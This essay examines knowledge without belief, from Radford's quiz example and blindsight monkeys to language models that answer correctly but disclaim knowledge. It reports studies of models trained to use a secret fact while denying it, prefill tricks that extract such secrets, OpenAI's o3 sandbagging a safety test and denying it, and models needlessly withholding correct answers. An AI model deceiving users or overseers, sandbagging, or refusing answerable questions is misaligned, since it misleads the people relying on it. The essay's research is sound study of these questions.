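Finding out which mechanism produced an answer and which produced the report on it does not settle whether the subject knew the answer. Philosophers have argued over that question since the 1960s, mostly using an example that Colin Radford published in 1966. Ambardekar retells it in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*. Tom quizzes Jean, a French Canadian, on English history. Jean insists that he knows none. He needs prompting, hesitates, and is fairly certain that his answers are wrong. But he gets five out of ten right, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, 1603. He then supposes that he might have learned that in a Shakespeare course.

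Radford held that Jean remembered the date and so knew it, but did not believe it. This contradicts the entailment thesis, that anyone who knows something also believes it. The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief, and most later analyses also require belief.

Luck is a poor explanation for Jean's score, because someone who picks a year at random within the right century has only a one in a hundred chance of being correct. But Jean also got half the answers wrong, and if he could not tell which half, he had good reason to doubt each answer.

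Most defenders of the thesis have replied that Jean doesn't believe the date and therefore doesn't know it. Taken alone, this reply assumes what Radford disputes. Ambardekar sets out a better argument. If Jean has a good reason for his doubts, that reason undermines his evidence, so he lacks knowledge. If he has no good reason, he is irrational, perhaps too irrational to be credited with knowledge. The second half of the argument is weaker, since a person can be needlessly nervous about a quiz and still remember a date.

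A few philosophers replied instead that Jean both knows and believes. L. Jonathan Cohen thought that belief shows in behaviour over a longer period than one quiz. David Armstrong suggested that such a person might believe both that Elizabeth died in 1603 and that she did not, but he considered the example too unclear to test a theory.

### What students said about Kate

Radford suspected that philosophers disagreed with him because they had learned the traditional analysis from a narrow set of examples. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, therefore put the question to passers-by on the University of Wisconsin–Madison campus. In their version of the story, the examinee, Kate, has clearly learned the date. She has reviewed it many times and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left,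 she panics, nothing comes to her, and she writes "1603" as a guess.

Each person read one story and answered one question, either whether the character knew the fact or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

| Story | Knows | Believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate panics and "guesses" the date | 87% | 37% |
| A driver forgets that a bridge is closed and heads for it | 67% | 50% |
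| A professor affirms that athletes are as able as other students but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
| After a horror film about aliens in taps, a viewer shouts at a friend not to turn one on | 83% | 30% |
| A husband insists that his wife is faithful, despite ample evidence of an affair | 87% | 67% |

The difference was statistically reliable for Kate, the professor and the film viewer. It also depended on the verb. When asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77 per cent agreed, about twice the 37 per cent who agreed that she "believed" it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that people took "thought" to mean "guessed" or "suspected", which is plausible for someone who has just written the date down. Still, the effect of the wording makes the 37 per cent seem less conclusive about Kate's state of mind.

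They claim only that the entailment thesis is not obvious, and the numbers support that claim. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, ran four more studies and also concluded that philosophers should not treat the thesis as the default.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain how someone could know something without believing it by borrowing an idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. On their account, knowing is a capacity to get something right, whereas believing is a tendency to act and think accordingly. A juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air and yet drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Kate has the capacity to produce the date, but for a minute or so she loses the tendency to rely on it.

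### A belief hidden by panic

In *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, Rose and Schaffer (2012) reply that Kate believed the date all along. They distinguish an occurrent belief, a thought that someone consciously endorses, from a dispositional belief, which is information available to the mind. People know that 7 + 5 = 12 while they are asleep, so knowledge can't require occurrent belief. Kate has the date in memory, and it presumably guided her "guess". In their view, panic hides her belief but doesn't remove it, just as a fragile glass stays fragile when packaging keeps it from breaking.

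They also repeated the survey, asking each person both questions. With the original story, the most common response was still that Kate knew and did not believe. In one new version, they explained that "believe" meant still holding the information in mind, even without access to it. In another, they kept the original wording of the question but added Dave, who had studied with Kate and was asleep during the exam. People were first asked whether Dave believed the date, and 83 per cent said he did.

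| Version of Kate's story | People | Knows and believes | Knows, does not believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 | 29% | 51% |
| "Believe" explained as holding the information | 46 | 61% | 20% |
| With the sleeping classmate | 53 | 47% | 19% |

The explained version nearly tells respondents the answer, because holding the information in mind is the main reason for saying that Kate knew. The version with the sleeping classmate is a better test, since the question about Kate stayed the same. Its result is good evidence that people use "believe" in more than one sense, but weaker evidence that knowledge entails belief, because about a fifth of the respondents still separated the two.

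Radford and his critics also disagree less than they seem to. Both can agree that Kate has the date in memory and does not consciously endorse it. They disagree about which of these facts determines whether she believes it.

Rose and Schaffer treat the prejudiced professor differently because her conflict lasts. They suspect that disapproval of her made people readier to say that she knew better. In a morally neutral version, an absent-minded professor thinks it is Saturday, but it is Wednesday and she does everything she normally does on Wednesdays. The share of people who ascribed knowledge without belief fell from 62 to 28 per cent. However, the new story also changed the professor's evidence. The first professor had seen figures showing that athletes did well, while the second had a broken phone that gave the day as Saturday. People may have denied that the second professor knew the day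 because of this evidence, regardless of her character.

### Three accounts of what the monkey believes

A monkey without V1 on one side touches a light in its affected field when every trial has a light, but when some trials are blank, it responds to such a light by touching the "no light" square. Whether it believes there was a light depends on what belief is. Marley-Payne points out in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that philosophers have long tied belief to both speech and action, but that only one of these ties can be essential when the two conflict.

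If a belief is whatever guides action, the monkey's accurate touches suggest that it believes a light appeared. But touching the "no light" square is also an action, which the monkey performs for the same kind of reward. So on this account the monkey believes one thing in the first task and the opposite in the second, unless defenders of the account can explain why one touch counts for more than the other. They could say that the monkey's brain has the information for choosing a corner but not for deciding whether anything appeared. That fits the behaviour well, but it leaves no plain answer to whether the monkey believes a light appeared.

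On the rival view, a belief is something the subject can report and reason with. Schwitzgebel (2021), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, describes an "intellectualist" version, in which sincerely endorsing a statement is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. Monkeys don't endorse statements, so applying the view to them requires a broader test. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, supplies one. He calls a content accessible when it is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech, and he drops the speech requirement so that animals such as chimpanzees can qualify. Block is defining a kind of consciousness, but his standard examples of it are thoughts and beliefs. By this test, the monkey does not believe that there was a light, because it does not use the light to work out which response will earn a reward.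 Kate does not believe the date during her minute of panic either.

The third account allows a belief to be partly present. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge tends to look there when they want one, to mention it when a guest is thirsty, to infer that there is beer in the house, and to feel surprise if the fridge is empty. A person with all of these dispositions has the belief and a person with none lacks it, but in some cases between these, neither description is quite right.

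The monkey without V1 is a natural example of in-between belief. It is disposed to touch the light when it has to pick a corner but mostly not when it can report a blank, and nobody can observe what it would feel. An in-between believer may act with full assurance in one situation and as if the thing were false in another, whereas a person who is half sure there is beer hedges consistently, perhaps by checking before offering one to a guest.

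Schwitzgebel also allows that a believer can have an excuse for not acting like one. A stingy man who hides his beer from visitors still believes that it is there, since he would behave like any other believer once they left. Kate's panic looks like such an excuse, but damage to V1 does not, because it lies within the animal, is permanent, and affects the response whenever a blank is possible. Rose and Schaffer's defence of Kate, that something temporary hides an intact belief, is therefore much less convincing for the monkey.

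Moore and Botterill (2023) reject Schwitzgebel's account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. Whether or not they are right, the account only describes the monkey's mixture of responses and doesn't explain it. An animal with an unusually strict criterion for reporting lights could show the same mixture.

### Guessing with and without a prompt

Block's main example is a patient with blindsight who reports seeing nothing but, when asked to guess, can tell a vertical line from a horizontal one. Until the patient guesses, he cannot use the information as a premise in his reasoning. Block cites the psychologist Anthony Marcel's remark that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Block concedes that the example takes some poetic licence, because such patients probably couldn't make out a glass there.

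He then imagines "superblindsight", in which the patient learns to prompt himself and the knowledge that there is a horizontal line just comes to him, much as some people know which way is north. The patient still reports no visual experience of the line, but it is now accessible to him, so on the second account he can believe that it is there. Kauffmann (2004), in *Superblindsight, Inverse Anton, and tweaking A-consciousness further*, denies that this would be a case of access without experience, and Block presents superblindsight only as a conceptual possibility. Block considers Helen, the monkey that found her way around without any prompting, but notes that she had some visual cortex left and that nobody controlled where the images of objects fell on her retina, so she may have seen the objects.

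In the monkey experiments, adding blank trials removed the prompt to guess. A monkey with superblindsight would pass this test because it would know that a light had appeared without seeing it. So the test shows more directly whether information is available without a prompt than whether the animal has a visual experience.

Block's example also separates seeing from knowing. The superblindsighted patient denies that he sees the line but claims to know it is there. Even an ordinary blindsight patient could come to know about the line indirectly. If he has learned that his guesses are usually right, hearing himself say "vertical" gives him a reason to believe the line is vertical.

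### Denying the fact and doubting the answer

"Disclaim" covers two responses. A subject may deny the fact, as the "no light" response seems to do, or may express low confidence in its own answer, as a monkey does when it bets low.

A monkey can consistently answer "seen" and bet low, because it can treat the picture as probably seen but the answer as too risky for a high bet. If monkey E from the 2017 memory experiment has a 65 per cent chance of being right that a picture was on the list, "seen" is the better answer. But with that monkey's rewards, a low bet would earn more juice on average (0.565 millilitres) than a high bet (0.52 millilitres).

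Ambardekar's own example has the same structure. Saraswati works out from several clues that Elizabeth died in 1603. She is more confident than not, but suspends judgement until she can get to a library. With a minute left in her exam, she writes the date down anyway. Ambardekar argues that she knows the date without fully believing it. This is open to dispute, because it is true only if her evidence is just barely good enough for knowledge. Either way, her caution does not conflict with what she wrote.

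By contrast, "there was a light in that corner" and "there was no light" cannot both be true of the same flash. The monkeys gave these responses on separate trials, so the conflict is between how they treated the same kind of flash in two tasks. The conflict is weaker if touching a corner meant only that the light was more likely to have been there than in the other corners.

Jean's statement that he knows no English history is different again, because it is about himself. If Radford is right, the statement is false, but it does not contradict the correct date he gives for Elizabeth's death, 1603.

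In the survey, 67 per cent of people said the husband believed the fact he denied, while Kate, who only doubted her answer, was credited with believing it by 37 per cent. The two stories differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that more of the husband's behaviour suggests belief. He grows anxious when his wife is late, and when a caller hangs up he wonders whether it was her lover. Apart from a slight delay, the monkeys that touched the "no light" square showed little such behaviour, so the case that they knew about the light rests almost entirely on how well they found it in the other task.

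## Language models that answer correctly and disclaim knowledge

Like Jean in Radford's example, a language model can give a correct answer and still produce a disclaimer, a statement that it does not know or cannot answer. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly calculating how likely each possible next token (a word or part of one) is. Developers train it on a very large body of text and then train it further to answer questions.

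At least four kinds of behaviour fit the description "answers correctly but disclaims knowledge". These examples are invented, though the one about gender follows a real experiment.

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Declining, then choosing correctly | Asked when Elizabeth I died, the model replies that it doesn't know. Given four years to choose from, it picks 1603. |
| Answering correctly with low stated confidence | The model answers 1603 and puts its chance of being right at 30 per cent. |
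| Using a fact but denying it | The model gives health advice that only suits a woman. Asked for the user's gender, it replies that it has no information about it. |
| Giving a general disclaimer | The model answers 1603 and adds that it may be mistaken. It adds the same sentence to every answer, right or wrong. |

### Withholding correct answers

To test whether a model declines questions it can answer, an experimenter needs both its answer to a question and its decision whether to decline that question. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, obtained both with a procedure based on animal experiments. A model first had to choose an answer from a list. In a separate request, Kumaran showed it the question and its answer again, and it had to either commit to the answer, which would then go to an imaginary user, or abstain, which stood for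 "I don't know".

The table shows how often four models abstained after right and wrong answers. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, given here with four options each. MMLU-Pro has harder questions with ten options, and the ones used here are from science and engineering. The numbers in most of the models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

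| Model | SimpleQA, right answers withheld | SimpleQA, wrong answers withheld | MMLU-Pro, right answers withheld | MMLU-Pro, wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.2% | 75.1% | 78.1% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.1% | 16.9% | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 84.6% | 60.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.8% | 13.1% | 18.1% | 40.5% |

Every model withheld incorrect answers more often than correct ones, so the disclaimers carried some information about whether an answer was correct. But GPT-4o withheld about 830 of its roughly 1,270 correct answers on SimpleQA. Of all the answers it withheld, 57 per cent were correct, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

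Some of those 830 answers must have been lucky guesses. If GPT-4o had guessed evenly among the four options whenever it lacked the answer, it would have made one lucky guess for every three errors. It withheld about 610 errors, which implies about 205 lucky guesses. However, 78 per cent of its errors were the wrong option closest in meaning to the right one, so it had probably often narrowed the choice to two. If it had always done so, it would have made as many lucky guesses as errors, leaving only about 215 correct answers that were not due to luck. The share of withheld correct answers that reflects real information is therefore between a quarter and three quarters.

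The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. The prompt used for these figures warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every SimpleQA question included the correct answer among its options. When Kumaran removed the warning, GPT-4o's overall abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72 to 35 per cent. The questions and the model were the same, so the warning had mainly raised the model's criterion for answering.

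Kumaran also tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Across 16 combinations of model and question set, they abstained on 4 to 46 per cent of questions, again more often after errors. These models are newer than GPT-4o, but the rates depend so much on wording and question set that no single figure describes how often current models disclaim knowledge needlessly.

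### Recognising an answer and producing it

Unlike an open question, a list of options also includes the correct answer, so a model may be able to pick out an answer that it would never have written unaided. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this difference in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions with a single correct answer, such as who someone's spouse is or which record label a musician belongs to, and generated 1,000 answers to each.

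They define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks possible answers:

knowledge = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

With two correct phrasings and ten wrong answers, for example, there are 20 pairs, and a score that ranks 15 of them correctly gives 0.75. Gekhman and colleagues compared two kinds of score. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, including the probability that it labels an answer true. The internal score comes from a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity as it processes a question and a possible answer.

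The internal score ranked answers better in all three models, by 40 per cent on average, but by 57 per cent in the Gemma model and only 14 per cent in the Llama model. On 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

These models gave wrong answers instead of disclaiming, so they are not an example of any of the four behaviours. But they show why a disclaimer can be consistent with a correct choice that follows it. A model that cannot produce "1603" may reply accurately that it doesn't know, and then recognise the year in a list. This explanation doesn't apply to Kumaran's results, because the models saw the options both when they answered and when they abstained.

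It is also somewhat unclear whether the internal score measures the model's knowledge or the classifier's. Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on answers to other questions, which they had marked as right or wrong. The classifier could not have learned the tested facts this way, but it did learn which features of the model's activity go with correct answers. Its success shows that a trained classifier can extract the information from the model's activity, but does not show that the model itself can use it.

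### What stated confidence predicts

A model can answer and report how sure it is instead of abstaining. Kumaran asked the model to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", before any mention of abstaining. He compared this rating with the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option when it answered.

The raw probabilities tend to be far too extreme, so he adjusted them with a single number *T*, fitted for each model and question set on separate questions. If ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of an option, then

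adjusted probability of an option = exp(ℓ/*T*) / sum of exp(ℓ/*T*) over all options

For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, *T* was 4.1. If one option's log-probability exceeds another's by 8.2, the raw odds are about 3,600 to 1, but dividing the difference by *T* reduces them to about 7 to 1.

He then measured how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, and answers the model later committed to from those it withheld. The measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Like metacognitive sensitivity, it ignores whether confidence is high or low overall. These are the SimpleQA results:

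| Model | Stated confidence, right or wrong | Stated confidence, commit or abstain | Adjusted probability, right or wrong | Adjusted probability, commit or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so correct answers with low stated confidence were not unusual. Stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would commit. Across all 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence scale, the AUC averaged 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. The adjusted probabilities showed no reliable difference on average, though for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA they also predicted commitment better than correctness.

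Despite this difference, stated confidence could still be an estimate of correctness. If a model commits to an answer whenever its estimate exceeds 60 per cent, the estimate will predict commitment perfectly, but some of those answers will still be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the adjusted probabilities could explain. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder predicted commitment (median AUC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer.

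However, a faulty estimate of correctness could produce the same pattern. If the model misjudges some of its answers, and both its confidence report and its later decision depend on this misjudgement, the errors in the estimate would predict commitment but be unrelated to correctness. Kumaran's analysis is good evidence that the report and the decision share something besides the evidence in the probabilities, but it doesn't establish what that is. He accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence.

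In Gemma 4, a classifier used the model's internal activity just after the answer, before any request to commit or abstain, to predict what the model would later decide. It predicted that decision with an AUC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of only 0.66. Altering this kind of activity changed how often the model abstained.

The reasoning models showed a similar excess for commitment in 15 of 16 combinations. But their adjusted probabilities were no longer clearly a better guide to correctness than stated confidence, which did better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two. A reasoning model has usually settled on one option by the time it gives its final answer, so we can learn little from that option's probability about earlier doubts. The probabilities therefore track correctness more closely mainly in models that answer immediately.

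### Higher confidence in invented answers

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report a more extreme result. They asked four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families) how confident they were in their answers, and found an AUC for correctness of between 0.28 and 0.36. Values below 0.5 mean that the models usually stated more confidence in made-up answers than in correct ones.

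Mason and Anand built their main set of 200 questions themselves. Half have answers that can be checked, and half are designed to provoke fabrication by asking about things such as nonexistent people, fictional diseases and future events. They describe the models as most confident on questions about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The models reported more uncertainty on questions that nobody could answer, such as what is in the next room. The inversion seems to come largely from questions with a false premise, so it would probably be smaller or absent in a set with fewer of them.

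Refusals could also lower the average confidence of correct responses. When asked about an invented disease, a model should say that it doesn't know the answer, and it is sensible for it to then report low confidence in having one. If the refusal is counted as correct, that low rating is included in the average.

Mason and Anand tested five more models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, but only on whether the spread of their token probabilities separated answerable from unanswerable questions. It did, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.88, but this doesn't show whether larger models also state more confidence in fabrications. Kumaran's models were mostly much larger than 8 billion parameters, and their confidence on the ten-step scale was slightly higher after right answers than after wrong ones. But his multiple-choice questions all had real answers, so either the size of the models or the kind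 of question could explain the difference.

### Using a fact and denying it

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it.

In one experiment, researchers trained Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 500 questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle. All the answers suited a user of one gender, but neither the questions nor the answers stated the user's gender. The researchers added examples in which the model denied knowing it. They also mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation so that the training would not make the user's gender unnaturally prominent inside the model.

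To test whether the model had learned the user's gender, the researchers gave it new two-choice questions whose correct answer depended on that gender. The model did far better than before training, and about as well as an untrained version that had been told the gender. But when a user asked what their gender was, the model replied that it had no information about it and could not determine it from the conversation.

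The second half of that reply is true. Nothing in the conversation indicates the user's gender, and the model would treat a user of the other gender the same way. It has learned something closer to a fixed assumption about all its users. The denial conflicts with the model's other answers, but not with anything the user has told it.

Cywiński and colleagues made two other kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. The other, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, follows instructions written in a simple code but does not reveal them. These are less clear examples of disclaiming knowledge, because someone who gives hints about a word while refusing to say it has not denied knowing it.

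The denials were also easy to get around. When the experimenters wrote the opening words of a reply for the model to continue, for example, the continuation often revealed the secret. Such methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in the gender and coded-instruction experiments.

The experiments show that training can produce a model that uses knowledge while denying that it has it, but not how often ordinary training does this. Cywiński and colleagues point out that their models learned their secrets in a single round of training on examples, whereas developers of commercial models use several stages. They also cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model deliberately did badly on a fictional safety test and then denied doing so. That denial was about what the model had done rather than what it knew, so it is at most related evidence.

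### Disclaimers that do not vary

A general disclaimer is the easiest of the four to misread. If a model adds "I may be mistaken" to every answer, the sentence is true, but it doesn't help a user tell correct answers from incorrect ones (its AUC for correctness is exactly 0.5). A notice that a company displays permanently under the chat window is even less informative, because the model does not produce it.

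A researcher has to compare a model's disclaimers across many questions, including some that it gets wrong, to tell whether they are general. Gemma 3's disclaimers on the MMLU-Pro questions were close to general. It withheld 83 per cent of its answers, and it was right on 38 per cent of those it committed to and 27 per cent of those it withheld. A single exchange in which it abstained on a correct answer could easily look like a failure to recognise that answer, when the model was abstaining on most questions.

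Constant confidence ratings are just as uninformative. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on the MMLU-Pro questions, 292 of its 296 valid ratings were 100, although only 60 per cent of the answers it rated were right.

### How rewards shift the rate

After a model has learned from text, developers often score its replies and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring rule affects how often it pays to disclaim. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points, and "I don't know" earns *a* points. A reply with probability *p* of being right earns on average *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), so answering pays when

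*p* > (*a* + *c*) / (1 + *c*)

If wrong answers and disclaimers both score zero, the confidence threshold for answering is zero and the model should always guess. Penalizing errors or rewarding disclaimers raises the threshold, just as the rewards and penalties in the monkey experiments determine when a high bet is worthwhile.

As an illustration, take 400 questions, 100 each with a chance of 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent that the model's answer is right. It would get 200 right if it answered them all. With no reward for disclaiming, a model that maximised its score would behave as follows:

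| Points lost for an error | Answers when *p* is above | Questions declined | Correct answers withheld | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | 300 | 120 | 20 |

The model has the same information in every row. A stricter rule reduces errors from 200 to 20, but the model then withholds 60 per cent of the answers it would have got right. Training can reduce both kinds of mistake at once only by improving the model's estimate of which answers are right. If every *p* were close to 0 or 1, even a strict rule would cause few needless disclaimers.

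Gemma 3 withheld 68 per cent of its SimpleQA answers and Gemma 4 only 15 per cent, although their accuracy was similar (54 and 58 per cent). Differences in training may explain the gap, but nobody has isolated the cause, and the two models differ in other ways. Kumaran suggests, without testing the idea, that current training may reward suitable caution and style without tying them closely to correctness. A rule that favours cautious wording could also produce general disclaimers, because if a caveat slightly raises the reward and never lowers it, the best policy is to add one to every answer.

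Scoring by correctness only works if the scorer can check the answer. Mason and Anand give the example of asking a model what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. The model should report the conclusion if the study exists and disclaim knowledge if it doesn't. They prove that a model responding to the question alone cannot do both reliably, because it gives each reply with the same probability in either situation. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because real models learn from text about the actual world, which may contain evidence of whether such a study exists.

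Their second proof is more directly relevant to training. If a scorer lacks the resources to check a plausible answer, a true answer and a fabricated one get the same reward, so the reward doesn't teach the model to give one and withhold the other. Mason and Anand add that scorers tend to prefer a plausible answer to a disclaimer, which would push models towards fabrication. They limit the result to checking answers while a model is in use, and note that people preparing training data can spend longer on each example. Developers can therefore still use questions with known answers to teach a model when to disclaim knowledge, but this does not guarantee that it will do so appropriately on questions nobody has checked.

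## Whether the models' disclaimers resemble the monkeys' reports

In the monkey experiments, researchers disturbed the brain and then measured answers and reports separately. The closest counterpart in a language model is to change its internal activity while it runs. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers. Researchers can replace these numbers or add a fixed pattern to them, which they call steering. Like muscimol, steering is temporary, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it.

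### Steering a model towards abstaining

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 SimpleQA questions, each with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They steered the model with a pattern of activity, calculated as the difference between its average activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and on 25 where that preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the pattern did not simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding the pattern pushed the model towards answering, and subtracting it pushed the model towards abstaining.

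Without steering, the model abstained on about 28 per cent of the questions. The strongest steering towards abstaining raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest steering towards answering lowered it to 7.0 per cent. Of the questions it answered, the model got 59.2 per cent right when steered towards abstaining and 53.7 per cent right when steered towards answering.

The model could always abstain during steering, so these figures do not show whether its ability to answer stayed the same, but they do allow a rough estimate of how well it could have answered the questions it declined. Steered towards abstaining, the model answered about 168 questions and got 99 right. Steered towards answering, it answered 465 and got 250 right. If it gave the same answers to the first 168 both times, it got about half of the other 297 right, twice the rate expected from guessing. Steering towards abstaining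 therefore probably made it withhold many answers it could have got right.

The model's result resembles the pulvinar result more than the area 9 result. The model declined more questions and was slightly more accurate on those it still answered, as happens when a subject becomes more selective about which questions to answer. Response competition could also explain some of the extra opt-outs in both experiments.

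Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 per cent of steering's effect on abstention to a shift in confidence and 26 per cent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they measured the shift in confidence by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining. Gemma gave whichever response was most probable, so this measure is almost the same as the decision itself. It would have shifted even if steering had only made the model readier to abstain, without changing its confidence in the answers. Like the pulvinar injections, the experiment cannot distinguish lower confidence from a higher threshold for answering.

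### Changing a rating after the answer

Researchers can also intervene after the model has answered. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the answer it had produced earlier, and asked it to rate how likely that answer was to be right. Accuracy stayed the same, but this was not a finding, because the answer was already in the text and their interventions could not change it.

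The most important position in the text was the line break directly after the answer. Steering the activity there raised or lowered the rating, but steering at the next token had no effect. A model of this kind processes text from left to right, so something that later influenced the rating was already present at the line break, before the model reached the request for a rating.

The researchers then took the activity at the line break from one question and inserted it into another. When a question with a high rating received activity from one with a low rating, its rating fell, and the reverse swap raised a low rating. Both changes were larger than those after swaps between questions with similar ratings, so the activity is unlikely to have represented only the content of the answer.

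In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activity at the line break with an average over 100 questions, half with high and half with low ratings. If the rating depended on that point alone, every answer should then have received the same rating, as in an animal whose bets are no longer related to its accuracy. The replacement only partially disrupted the ratings, which they attribute to other layers or other routes carrying the same information. As a technique, this comes closest to silencing area 9. But they measured how much the ratings changed, not how well the ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones, so the experiment does not show whether metacognitive sensitivity fell.

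### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model can also decline a question because it does not recognise the name in it. In *Do I Know This Entity*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They found one pattern inside the models that was active almost only for known names and another that was active almost only for unknown ones.

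When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name pattern, the smaller model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the model's ability to produce that pattern made refusals much rarer. The model had no correct answers to lose on these questions, so the refusal rate doesn't show whether performance survived. For known names, they show the model refusing to answer about a famous basketball player, but this example doesn't measure accuracy.

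The steering may also have impaired recall itself. To answer such a question, parts of the model extract facts from its representation of the name, and the unknown-name pattern weakened this process even for known names. An intervention that blocks retrieval and produces a disclaimer is closer to silencing the lateral geniculate nucleus, which impaired both categorisation and the opt-out. The steering was also about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, compared with at most 6 per cent in the abstention experiment.

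In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a related mechanism makes declining the default. Patterns that promote a refusal become active whenever the model replies to a user, and patterns for familiar names suppress them. The model declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because it does not recognise the name, but answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan. When researchers weakened the patterns for known answers on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave a word that suggested uncertainty. Strengthening the patterns for unfamiliar names did not by itself make it decline. The researchers tested single prompts, so there is no accuracy score to compare before and after these changes.

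Recognising a name is also a poor way to check an answer. When someone asked the same model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known paper that he did not write. The familiar name seems to have suppressed the refusal even though the model did not have the answer. A monkey would make a similar mistake if it bet high whenever a picture looked familiar, regardless of what it had answered.

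So far, only systems much simpler than language models have shown the full dissociation. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI*, Phua (2025) built small agents that acted in a grid world, some with a separate module that summarised their internal state. Switching the module off left their task performance largely intact, but their confidence no longer tracked whether their choices were correct. Phua calls this "synthetic blindsight", though a loss of metacognitive sensitivity is closer to the area 9 result than to a "no light" response. He had also designed the agents' confidence to depend on this module, so the result is less surprising than it would be in a language model not designed that way.

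### Five conditions for a close match

A disclaimer supports the same kind of conclusion as a monkey's report only if it meets several conditions.

1. The answer and the report concern the same content. Otherwise both may be accurate.
2. The report tracked accuracy before the disturbance. A report that never did so has no link to lose.
3. The report had consequences for the subject, which gave it a reason to report accurately.
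4. An intervention shows what caused the failure.
5. The data exclude a mere change of criterion.

The fourth condition requires more than a signal inside the model. *To See or To Please* (2026) describes nine models that answer questions about images. Their internal activity differed between real and blank images, but they still invented answers about the blank ones, at rates from 1.1 to 99.4 per cent depending on the model. According to the paper, such a signal may play no part in the model's decision.

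The fifth condition also applies to studies of people. Researchers have produced blindsight-like behaviour in healthy people by applying magnetic pulses over the visual cortex, and *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* notes that some critics attribute such behaviour to response bias.

| Case | Same content | Tracked accuracy before | Had consequences | Intervention shows the cause | Excludes a change of criterion |
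|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys without V1 | Partly | Not a confidence report | Yes | Yes | Largely, for monkeys T and A |
| Pulvinar silenced | Partly | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |
| Area 9 silenced | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Model declines, then chooses correctly | Only with the same options both times | Weakly | Only as an instruction | Partly | No |
| Model states low confidence in a correct answer | Yes | Barely | No | Partly | No |
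| Model uses a fact but denies it | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Model gives a general disclaimer | No | No | No | No | No |

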